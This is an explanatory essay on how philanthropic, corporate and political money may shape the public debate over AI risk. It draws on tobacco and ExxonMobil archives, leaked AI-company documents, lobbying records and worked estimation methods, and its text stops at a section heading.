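# Measuring how funding shapes the public debate over AI risk

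## What it would mean for money to shape the debate over AI risk

The debate over AI risk is about what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely that harm is, and what governments and companies should do to prevent it. Some people worry mainly about harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, false information and loss of privacy. Others worry mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Still others think both worries are exaggerated and that strict rules would do more damage than the technology. These groupings are rough, and *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes many people whose views fit none of them.

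Much of the research, advocacy and campaigning in this debate depends on fairly few funders. A leading funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its main backer is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, also names Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. Critics link these donors to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and calculation to do the most good they can.

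Companies and their executives also fund political groups. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports giving $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that none of it is used to influence elections. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit that may do political work and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must name their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the president of OpenAI and investors in the company fund Leading the Future.

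### The rival claims

Some critics accuse AI companies of talking up existential risk for profit. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. On this view, strict rules favour large developers because start-ups cannot afford the tests and lawyers needed to comply. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) makes much the same accusation against AI firms in general. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called such accounts of the company's policy inaccurate, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Neither Hoffman nor Sacks is disinterested,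 since Hoffman's firm has invested in Anthropic (Fortune, 2025) and Sacks has a venture capital firm of his own.

The charge of capture can be at least partly checked. Anthropic wants independent evaluation of the most powerful models, civil penalties, and a government power to block dangerous models. Those rules would also bind Anthropic, so they would amount to capture only if they burdened its rivals more. The text of a bill shows whether small developers are exempt.

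Another version of the accusation is that existential risk serves as a distraction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that in March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. European legislators were then negotiating the AI Act, with its rules on documented harms. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the warning about extinction, and some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaigning group AlgorithmWatch, sees this sequence as a sign of strategy. He has no document that shows one, and he thinks the executives probably noticed a useful story rather than agreed on it in secret.

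In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) evaluate the distraction argument step by step. According to this argument, talk of existential risk has four effects that draw attention away from present harms: it raises investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies frame the subject around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. They find the causal links weakest. For example, the release of ChatGPT explains the investment boom more simply than warnings of extinction do. The total amount of attention may also not be fixed, so concern about one danger could increase concern about another, although they accept that some trade-off is possible. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute,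 which published the March 2023 letter, so this analysis too comes in part from a party to the dispute.

The opposite accusation is that companies and investors play down risk to avoid rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on allies who support lighter regulation. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. Swoboda and colleagues mention another kind of evidence. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that the company's staff agreements kept employees from warning officials about safety risks. This allegation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants the public frightened.

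Philanthropists are also accused of bringing existential risk into policy from above. Sacks calls the donors and their grantees a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relies on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations and traces much of their money, more than $1 billion in all, to a few donors. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Critics who want more regulation than Sacks does have made a similar complaint. The AI researcher Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, argued that effective altruism was driving the field's research agenda. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, objects instead that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them.

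### Influence as a counterfactual

All of these accusations rest on a motive. According to Bristow and colleagues, discussion of existential risk makes a company's product sound powerful, leads regulators to ask it for advice, and interests recruits and investors. The company gains these things whether or not the risk is real. But it also gains when people don't discuss risk, because it avoids rules and bad publicity. Since a company has a motive either way, finding one cannot show that money changed anything.

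Money shaped the debate over AI risk to the extent that what people said, heard or decided differs from what it would have been without the money. Researchers need to measure these three outcomes separately, because a grant can double a group's output without reaching any new readers, and a campaign can reach millions without changing a vote. Researchers can observe only what happened with the money, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it, using evidence such as similar groups that received nothing, the same groups before they received funding, or an experiment that randomly assigns who sees a message.

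"Without the money" is also ambiguous, because it could mean without one donor's grant or without any philanthropic money. If Coefficient Giving had refused a certain grant, Tallinn might have paid instead, and the refusal would then have had almost no effect. Removing all philanthropic money at once could still have a large effect. People arguing about donors often conflate the two.

Sacks's own evidence shows how much the conclusion depends on what US opinion is compared with. He cited polls in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that the benefits of AI outweigh its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy, so Chinese opinion is a poor guide to what Americans would think if the donors had given nothing. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected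 at the time that people fear cheating, bias and job loss, which are not what the billionaires talk about. That objection is less convincing now. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But company leaders had also been issuing loud warnings that month, so the poll does not vindicate Sacks either.

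A Senate case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the chamber's work on AI policy, and Müller and Spielkamp see the placement as a direct channel of influence. It was certainly a channel, but Heinrich had helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before the fellow arrived, and would have been an obvious choice for the leading role anyway. Showing influence would require evidence that the fellow shaped the senator's positions.

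### Selection, facilitation, conversion and agenda-setting

Money can be associated with an opinion for several reasons, only some of which involve anyone changing their mind. One is selection, in which a funder gives to people or groups who already hold the view it favours. The early history of the field looks largely like this. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up advanced AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff concluded that a superintelligence could do enormous harm. A small circle of private donors funded it at the time, well before the subject attracted public attention. Donors who took up the cause later were funding people who already held this view.

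Facilitation means that money lets a group say more, or be heard more widely, without changing what it believes. An organisation that a donor helped to start has no earlier position for the money to change, so the natural question is whether it would exist without the money, and at what size. For example, the Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government offices, received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

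Most accusers seem to mean conversion, in which money changes the position a person or group takes. Agenda-setting is harder to see, since it concerns what nobody studies or says because nobody pays for it. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that funders drawn to calculable catastrophes neglect slower routes to disaster, for instance when human rights violations lead to the decay of democracy, which in turn leads to a failure to cooperate against larger threats. They admit that the suspicion needs empirical research, which is difficult because a study that no one carried out leaves no text to analyse. The best substitute is usually to compare the topics that differently funded researchers choose. The same suspicion applies to company-funded research.

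Suppose a funder supports ten groups, and a year later nine of them favour licensing, a rule that requires developers to get a permit before releasing a powerful AI model. A critic who ignored these distinctions might conclude that the funder had bought nine supporters.

If the same nine favoured licensing before the grant, the money seems to have converted none of them. The nine-out-of-ten figure then reflects which groups the funder chose, and that choice alone would produce a strong correlation between grants and opinions. The money may still have mattered by keeping groups open. If four of the nine would otherwise have closed, legislators would have heard from five groups that supported licensing instead of nine. A before-and-after comparison could also miss a real effect on opinion in two ways. Groups may have adopted the position to win the grant, so their earlier views need to be measured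 before they applied. And if half of the comparable groups without a grant stopped supporting licensing during the year, the grant may have kept the nine from doing the same.

If only four of the ten favoured licensing beforehand, at least five changed position, and conversion becomes a serious possibility. But an alarming incident might have moved everyone. Suppose that twenty similar groups received no grant, and that support among them rose from eight to fourteen, or from 40% to 70%. Support among the funded groups rose from 40% to 90%. The estimated effect of the money is the difference between the two changes:

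(90 − 40) − (70 − 40) = 20 percentage points,

which is two groups out of ten, where the critic counted nine. Economists call this method difference in differences. It gives the right answer only if the funded groups would have moved in step with the others had they received nothing, and a shrewd funder may pick exactly the groups that are about to come round. With so few groups, a difference of two could also be chance.

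### What tobacco and climate change can lend

Most of the methods for separating these possibilities come from research on tobacco and climate change. Kayser-Bril describes how the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more evidence. Fossil fuel interests later funded doubt about global warming in a similar way. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal papers, and tax filings revealed many of the grants behind climate campaigns. Scholars could also compare funded statements with the well-established facts that smoking causes cancer and burning fossil fuels warms the planet. This made it much easier to interpret a funding effect, a statistical association between who paid for a study and what it concluded, as distortion.

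There is no such yardstick for the largest question about AI, which is how dangerous it is. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, judge the danger so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. A study could find that groups with a certain funder rate the risk higher than groups without it, but this would not show which groups' judgment the money had distorted. Funded claims about narrower questions are easier to check. For example, researchers can test whether a given model can find serious flaws in software.

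The other difference is that funded interests stand on several sides and partly overlap. Tobacco researchers could usually compare industry-funded work with work whose funders had no stake in cigarettes. In AI, "industry" includes both Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future, who fund efforts to promote opposite policies. Philanthropy also overlaps with industry. Peter Thiel was the lead donor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and then became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, as Campos and Schiff relate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of safety funding depends on two AI companies going public. A comparison of "funded" with "independent" voices may therefore compare two funded groups. Opposing campaigns may also cancel out, so that the final vote shows no effect even though each campaign had one.

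A funded claim may also be true. As Adelstein said of the donors, the agreement of some wealthy people is no argument against a risk. Likewise, investors' funding is no argument against a claim that a certain rule would hold back useful technology. Who paid matters more when readers cannot check a claim and have to decide how far to trust it. Funding can also affect which arguments reach readers. A donor who pays only for sound arguments, all of them on one side, can still leave the public with an unbalanced view.

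## Internal documents and insider interviews

Companies write their public statements for customers, voters and regulators, so they are poor evidence of what a company wants. Employees are usually franker with each other, because a colleague who has to carry out a plan needs to know its purpose. Internal documents are therefore the strongest evidence of intent. They also carry dates, so a researcher can compare what an organisation knew at a given time with what it told the public.

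### The tobacco archive

Much of what historians know about the tobacco industry's intentions comes from a leak and a series of lawsuits. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, secretly copied several thousand pages of papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and in 1994 they reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Minnesota sued the tobacco companies the same year and forced them to hand over more than 30 million pages. The courts also released papers the companies had withheld as confidential communications with their lawyers, after finding signs that the lawyers had helped further a fraud. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to publish what they had handed over, and the university now keeps more than 14 million documents online.

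In 1954 tobacco companies publicly promised to support research into smoking and health, and they created a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to award the grants. In notes from 1978, a Philip Morris executive described this body as an industry "shield". Lawyers chose some of its projects, partly to find friendly witnesses for trials. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, summed up the wider strategy in a 1972 memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

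A list of grants could not have revealed this purpose, because without the memos the grants could pass for corporate charity. Many of the scientists who took the money were respectable and did honest work on subjects such as genetics and viruses, and they did not have to change their minds about smoking. The money worked largely through agenda-setting, by paying for research into other causes of disease and letting the companies describe the harm from cigarettes as an open question.

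The archive is much weaker evidence of the strategy's effect. Panzer called it brilliantly conceived, but he was judging his own industry's work and had no measurement of how many people kept smoking because of it.

### ExxonMobil in private and in public

Anyone who quotes a few damaging memos can be accused of leaving out others that contradict them. In 2015, after journalists reported that ExxonMobil had long understood global warming while disputing it in public, the company called the quotations "deliberately cherry-picked", published some of the papers and challenged the public to read them all. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

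They collected 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles. They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans, and what it said about how serious and solvable the problem is. One author coded all the documents, then both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed 93% of the time on the cause of warming. Their intercoder reliability, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, although both coders knew which documents were advertisements and what the study was testing.

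Of the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal papers acknowledged that humans were warming the planet. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. One advertorial, "Unsettled Science", used a reconstruction of Sargasso Sea temperatures in a way that the scientist who had produced the data called "very misleading".

The 80% figure depends heavily on Supran and Oreskes's decision to excuse doubts about whether warming was happening in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts about the human role in documents from 1995 or earlier. They did this because the main international scientific panel had not yet settled those points. Almost all the internal documents are that old. Without the allowance, only 17% of them acknowledge human-caused warming without also doubting it, which is close to the figure for the advertorials. Another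 61% both acknowledge and doubt it, and 22% only doubt it. The private discussion was therefore mixed, while the advertisements presented mainly one side of it. This contrast is still damaging, since most of the advertorials appeared later, when the science had become firmer.

Supran and Oreskes had a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, since ExxonMobil itself had put forward 22 of the 32 internal papers and nearly all of the peer-reviewed ones. But the internal set consists of what journalists found and what the company chose to release, and outsiders cannot tell what the remaining files contain.

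Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999. Most of the internal papers came from Exxon, while Mobil placed the earlier advertorials, so the gap between the papers and the advertorials might partly reflect a difference between the two companies. Supran and Oreskes (2020) replied in *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. They examined further documents and concluded that Mobil had also done mainstream climate research before the merger, and that Exxon had also spread doubt. The 2017 study had already reported that Mobil helped write an industry primer in 1995 that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, then told newspaper readers two years later, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play".

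*Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), by the same authors, looked for subtler differences in 180 documents. It compared how often words appeared in each type of document and used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts into themes based on which words occur together. It found that the advertorials relied heavily on the language of climate "risk" and consumer "demand" for energy. This language presented warming as a possibility rather than a fact and shifted responsibility from the company to its customers. The method can detect changes in emphasis that a count of true and false statements would miss, but inferring intention from emphasis still requires interpretation.

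This research also had funders with a stake in the subject. Harvard University's *What Exxon Mobil Didn't Say about Climate Change*, an op-ed by the two authors, names the funders as Harvard and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a philanthropy that had also supported some of the 2015 reporting. Readers can check the coding against the documents, so they can judge the conclusion without having to trust the funders.

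### OpenAI's emails and lobbying papers

No comparable collection exists for any AI company. The largest release so far came from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company in 2024. In an email to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. Three months earlier, he had publicly described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Altman voiced this fear before he had an AI product to sell, which counts against the idea that AI companies invented it as advertising. But he was writing to a wealthy man who already shared the fear and whose support he wanted, so the email is weaker evidence of sincerity than a private diary would be.

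Another email shows that OpenAI's private reasons for openness differed from its public ones. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. A few weeks later, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 because it weakened Musk's complaint that the company had betrayed its founding ideals. Each party to a lawsuit releases what helps its case, so the emails can't be treated as representative of everything the founders wrote.

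Freedom-of-information requests can also uncover documents that companies send to governments. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of *TIME* published one that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. Altman had recently been calling for regulation in speeches around the world. The two positions are compatible, since he mainly wanted rules for more powerful future systems, but his audiences would not have learned from the speeches that OpenAI was seeking lighter treatment for a product it already sold.

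### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Only four months earlier, the company had publicly told Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as American Bazaar (2026) reported, and to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models.

The draft covered the same subjects, but many safety advocates thought its terms were weak. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have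 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's draft had no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. It required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim found some parts of Anthropic's draft better, including its rules on company security and models that escape containment.

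Anthropic's account of the document shifted. A spokesperson first said that it represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, then said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill. In his statement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he said that the damage thresholds came from California law and promised to revise the section on state laws. In December Dario Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his staff had exceeded their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*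 (2026). He maintained that the company's position had not changed.

The public and private positions differ most clearly on state laws, and Anthropic has conceded that the draft's wording on those was too broad. Whether the rest of the draft departs from the public position depends on what counts as a rigorous federal law, which is a policy dispute. The company's reasons are also uncertain. Hashim thinks it put business interests ahead of safety. Mowshowitz suspects that it fears a government that might use such powers against it. Cimino mentioned members of Congress who are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also limit regulation, so the draft may have been an attempt to win their votes. All three explanations fit the text. Emails between the drafters might clarify the company's reasons, but none have become public.

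The draft is evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to burden smaller rivals. A company with that aim would have little reason to propose unlicensed evaluators and a blocking power that the government could rarely use. Anthropic might still benefit from replacing many state laws with a lenient federal one.

### Scripts for influencers

The closest AI counterpart to the tobacco memos is a set of instructions for social media influencers. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the messages of Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future. Lorenz learned about the campaign when one of the agencies, SM4, invited her to join it. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release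 from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces parts of her article.

An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted "a push to mention China and America". In the sample messages, a parent says they have just learned that if China wins the AI race, it could take American jobs and collect their children's personal data. According to a briefing document, the campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and would now seek out left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men who post about lifestyle.

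This is an example of framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its aspects, causes or remedies stand out more than others. The sample script attributes the danger of AI to a foreign rival and leaves out the possible failings of American companies. The briefing document and sample messages came from Build American AI, so they are better evidence of its intentions than the agency employee's summary.

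The campaign also makes it easier than usual to judge what would have been said without the money. A parenting influencer might have mentioned AI anyway, but probably not in these terms and at this moment. One of them, Uche Madson, told 412,000 Instagram followers that investment in American AI was important. She labelled the post as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor. The money seems to have bought the statement, whether or not she already agreed with it. A script cannot show how many viewers changed their minds about China or AI rules.

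Both sides of the debate pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute openly runs a programme that funds creators to make content about AI and its risks. The same tests apply to it: whether the funder supplies the message and whether viewers learn who paid.

### What policy insiders report

Much lobbying leaves no document that outsiders can obtain, so researchers also interview people who see it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels of industry influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

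| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research that officials then rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selectively releasing facts | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
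| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Deliberately slowing down rule-making | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

Most participants worried that companies would bring about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. The interviews therefore offer little evidence of the kind of regulatory capture that David Sacks accuses Anthropic of. Nor did most participants think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

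One participant described academic funding in a way that closely matches selection. This person said companies can back researchers whose sincere convictions already "happen to line up with theirs" and need not pay anyone to think differently. This is useful testimony about how selection works, but it cannot show how common selection is.

The counts measure how many interviews a channel came up in, and a channel that everyone notices may have less effect than one that few people see. Showing participants a prepared table probably made the listed channels easier to name. Wei and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews are almost three years old and predate the large election campaigns of 2026, so the low count for donations may be out of date.

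The interviews covered only industry's influence, which is the study's largest gap for a comparison of funders. In one interview, even grantmakers at a philanthropic foundation discussed the influence of companies rather than their own. The study was done at RAND, a research institute that paid for it with gifts from supporters, and Open Philanthropy had made large grants to RAND in 2023. This does not make the answers wrong, but it raises the question of whether funding affected the study, as it would if an AI company paid for a study of philanthropic influence.

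### What exists for philanthropic funders

No lawsuit has opened the files of a major AI-risk funder as Minnesota's lawsuit opened those of the tobacco companies. Some funders publish their reasons for grants. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership, which included a seat on OpenAI's board, and not simply from the money. It also disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was open about its intent to influence OpenAI, but it wrote this account for publication, so the account is comparable to a company's public statements. No internal papers are available to compare it with.

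The bankruptcy of FTX exposed some of one donor's private papers. In a 2023 lawsuit, the exchange's new managers cited a memo between Sam Bankman-Fried's brother and an officer of the FTX Foundation. It proposed buying the island nation of Nauru and building a shelter there where effective altruists could survive a global catastrophe. The memo suggests that some people around this donor took catastrophe seriously in private as well as in public. However, it is a single document about catastrophes in general, and it does not show how the foundation treated groups that disagreed with it.

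During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. It asked about their funding, among other things, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. Calvin, whose group Encode received a subpoena, made it public in October 2025, called it intimidation and said Encode would not hand over its documents.

The most useful documents would be grant applications, including rejected ones, and funders' comments on early drafts. They could show conversion if a group dropped a position after a funder objected to it, or selection if a funder regularly turned down capable applicants because they held other views. Researchers would need the same documents from company-funded programmes to compare companies with foundations. There are more leaked and disclosed documents about AI companies than about foundations, but companies also face more lawsuits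 and send governments more documents that journalists can request, so the imbalance is poor evidence that companies behave worse.

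## Tracing grants, lobbying and campaign money

Internal documents become public unpredictably, through a leak, a lawsuit or a company's own decision. Payment records appear more regularly, because tax, lobbying and election laws require many organisations to report their payments. No single record covers everything, so researchers have to combine several.

### How to follow the money

Suppose a US think tank publishes a report in favour of licensing AI developers, and a researcher wants to know who funds the think tank. Most think tanks are 501(c)(3) organisations, charities that may do research and education but may not support political candidates. The think tank's annual tax return, Form 990, lists its income, spending and senior staff pay, but the public version leaves out donors' names.

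The researcher therefore has to search from the funders' side. Private foundations must list every grant on their own tax returns, with the recipient, the amount and a short purpose. Databases such as Foundation Directory Online make these lists searchable by recipient, and some funders also publish their grants online with fuller explanations. The total of the grants to the think tank is the part of its income that has a known source.

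This search finds foundations much more easily than companies. A company that gives directly to a think tank doesn't have to publish a list of its gifts, so a tally of known funders will tend to overstate philanthropy's share. Tax returns also appear late, because a nonprofit whose financial year ends in December can extend its filing deadline to the following November. Many returns for 2026 will not appear until late 2027.

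Lobbying reports come out sooner, because US lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file them every quarter. The reports list clients, lobbyists, subjects and total lobbying income or costs. Filers don't have to break down the money by subject, name the officials they met or say which side they took. People generally don't have to register if they spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, so a former official who mostly gives strategic advice can stay out of the records.

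Election filings contain the most detail. A super PAC must name everyone who gives it more than $200 in a year, along with each donor's employer. It must also list its payments and report which candidate each advertisement supports or opposes.

In the European Union, the main source is the Transparency Register, which the European Parliament, Council and Commission run together. Lobbyists generally must register before meeting commissioners or senior officials. Companies report their yearly lobbying costs in broad bands and list the EU laws they try to influence. Groups that represent no commercial interest report their whole budget instead, and name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of that budget. This makes the Register better than a US tax return for identifying who pays for a nonprofit. But registrants write their own entries, and a company that lobbies ministers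 in Paris or Berlin about the AI Act doesn't have to report that lobbying in the Register.

### Where the trail breaks

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends grants. The charity's tax return lists the grants but does not show which donor recommended each one.

A 501(c)(4) group can keep its donors' names out of election filings by passing their money to a super PAC, which then reports the group as its donor. Tax rules limit this because politics cannot be the group's primary activity. Lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of its spending.

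Shell companies can hide who made a payment or who received it. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Secretly Funded Pop-up Super PAC Targeting Kentucky* (2026) describes a case unrelated to AI, in which the company Tamarack Aspen allegedly passed $3.5 million from a hidden donor to a super PAC. A shell company can also stand between a super PAC and the firms that make its advertisements, which hides those firms even when the donors are public.

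Grants can be hard to trace even when nobody is hiding them. Coefficient Giving mostly recommends grants that other people's foundations then pay, so searching tax returns for its name would miss much of the money it directs. The largest payer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024, Coefficient Giving was also advising more than twenty other philanthropists.

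### Brulle's studies of climate groups

The sociologist Robert Brulle used tax records to study US organisations that oppose action on climate change. For *Institutionalizing delay* (Brulle, 2014), he listed 118 such organisations and matched them with grants from 140 foundations, according to Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*. Most of the money he could identify between 2003 and 2010 came from conservative foundations and, increasingly, from the donor-advised fund Donors Trust.

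Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* reported that the organisations' combined income averaged just over $900 million a year. That figure includes all the income of think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation, which also work on taxes, health care and defence, so the organisations spent at most this much on climate work and probably far less.

Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *Obstructing action*, tried to estimate the real amount. They judged 128 of 508 candidate organisations to be part of the opposition to climate action. They found 49,354 grants to these organisations from 2003 to 2018, worth $2.65 billion. The richest 1% of grant makers supplied 67% of that sum.

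Known grants made up about 26% of the organisations' contributions. The other 74% came from sources the researchers could not identify, which could include companies, wealthy individuals and many small donors. Donors Trust and a sister fund supplied 13.7% of the known grants, and the original donors of that money are also unknown.

To estimate climate spending, Brulle and colleagues downloaded more than 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites. They ran a topic model on a sample of 20,000, applied it to the rest, and counted a document as climate-related if climate or energy was its most prominent theme. They then multiplied each organisation's yearly spending by the climate share of its documents. The result was $36 million a year, about 6% of average contributions of $616 million, although the paper elsewhere gives the share as about 8%.

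The adjustment also changed the trend. Contributions to the organisations rose from $357 million in 2003 to $808 million in 2018, but their estimated climate spending peaked at $57 million in 2012 and then declined. Anyone looking only at income would have thought their climate campaign was still growing.

The $36 million estimate still does not cover all spending against climate policy. The later study included only 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) organisations, so it left out trade associations, which the 2014 study had included. Trade associations are one of the main ways companies campaign together.

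### The same calculation for an AI think tank

An AI think tank with a budget of $20 million might publish 200 documents in a year, 30 of them about AI risk. That is 15% of its output, so Brulle's method would count 15% of its budget, or $3 million, as spending on AI risk.

This assumes that every document costs the same. If *s* is the share of documents about AI risk, and *k* is the cost of one of them relative to any other document, the estimate becomes

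budget × (*s* × *k*) / (*s* × *k* + 1 − *s*).

With *k* = 1, this is the simple calculation. If the AI-risk documents are long technical reports that cost three times as much as the others, the estimate more than doubles. If they are mostly blog posts, it falls by almost two thirds. The estimate depends even more on how "AI risk" is defined.

| Assumption | Share of budget | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
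| 15% of documents, all at equal cost | 15% | $3.0 million |
| AI-risk documents cost three times as much | 34.6% | $6.9 million |
| AI-risk documents cost a third as much | 5.6% | $1.1 million |
| Count everything on AI policy (40% of documents) | 40% | $8.0 million |
| Count only existential risk (4% of documents) | 4% | $0.8 million |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although every row uses the same budget and documents. Critics who want the spending to look large can choose a broad definition, and defenders a narrow one, without getting any fact wrong. A study should therefore fix the definition before calculating the total, and publish the range as well as the central figure.

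Dividing the $3 million among funders requires another assumption. A foundation that gave $2 million supplied a tenth of the budget, so a proportional split attributes $300,000 of the AI-risk work to it. If the grant was only for AI-risk work, the right figure is $2 million. The method doesn't work at all for some organisations. The Horizon Institute mainly places fellows in government offices, so the text on its website is a poor measure of how it spends its money.

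### The philanthropic network in Washington

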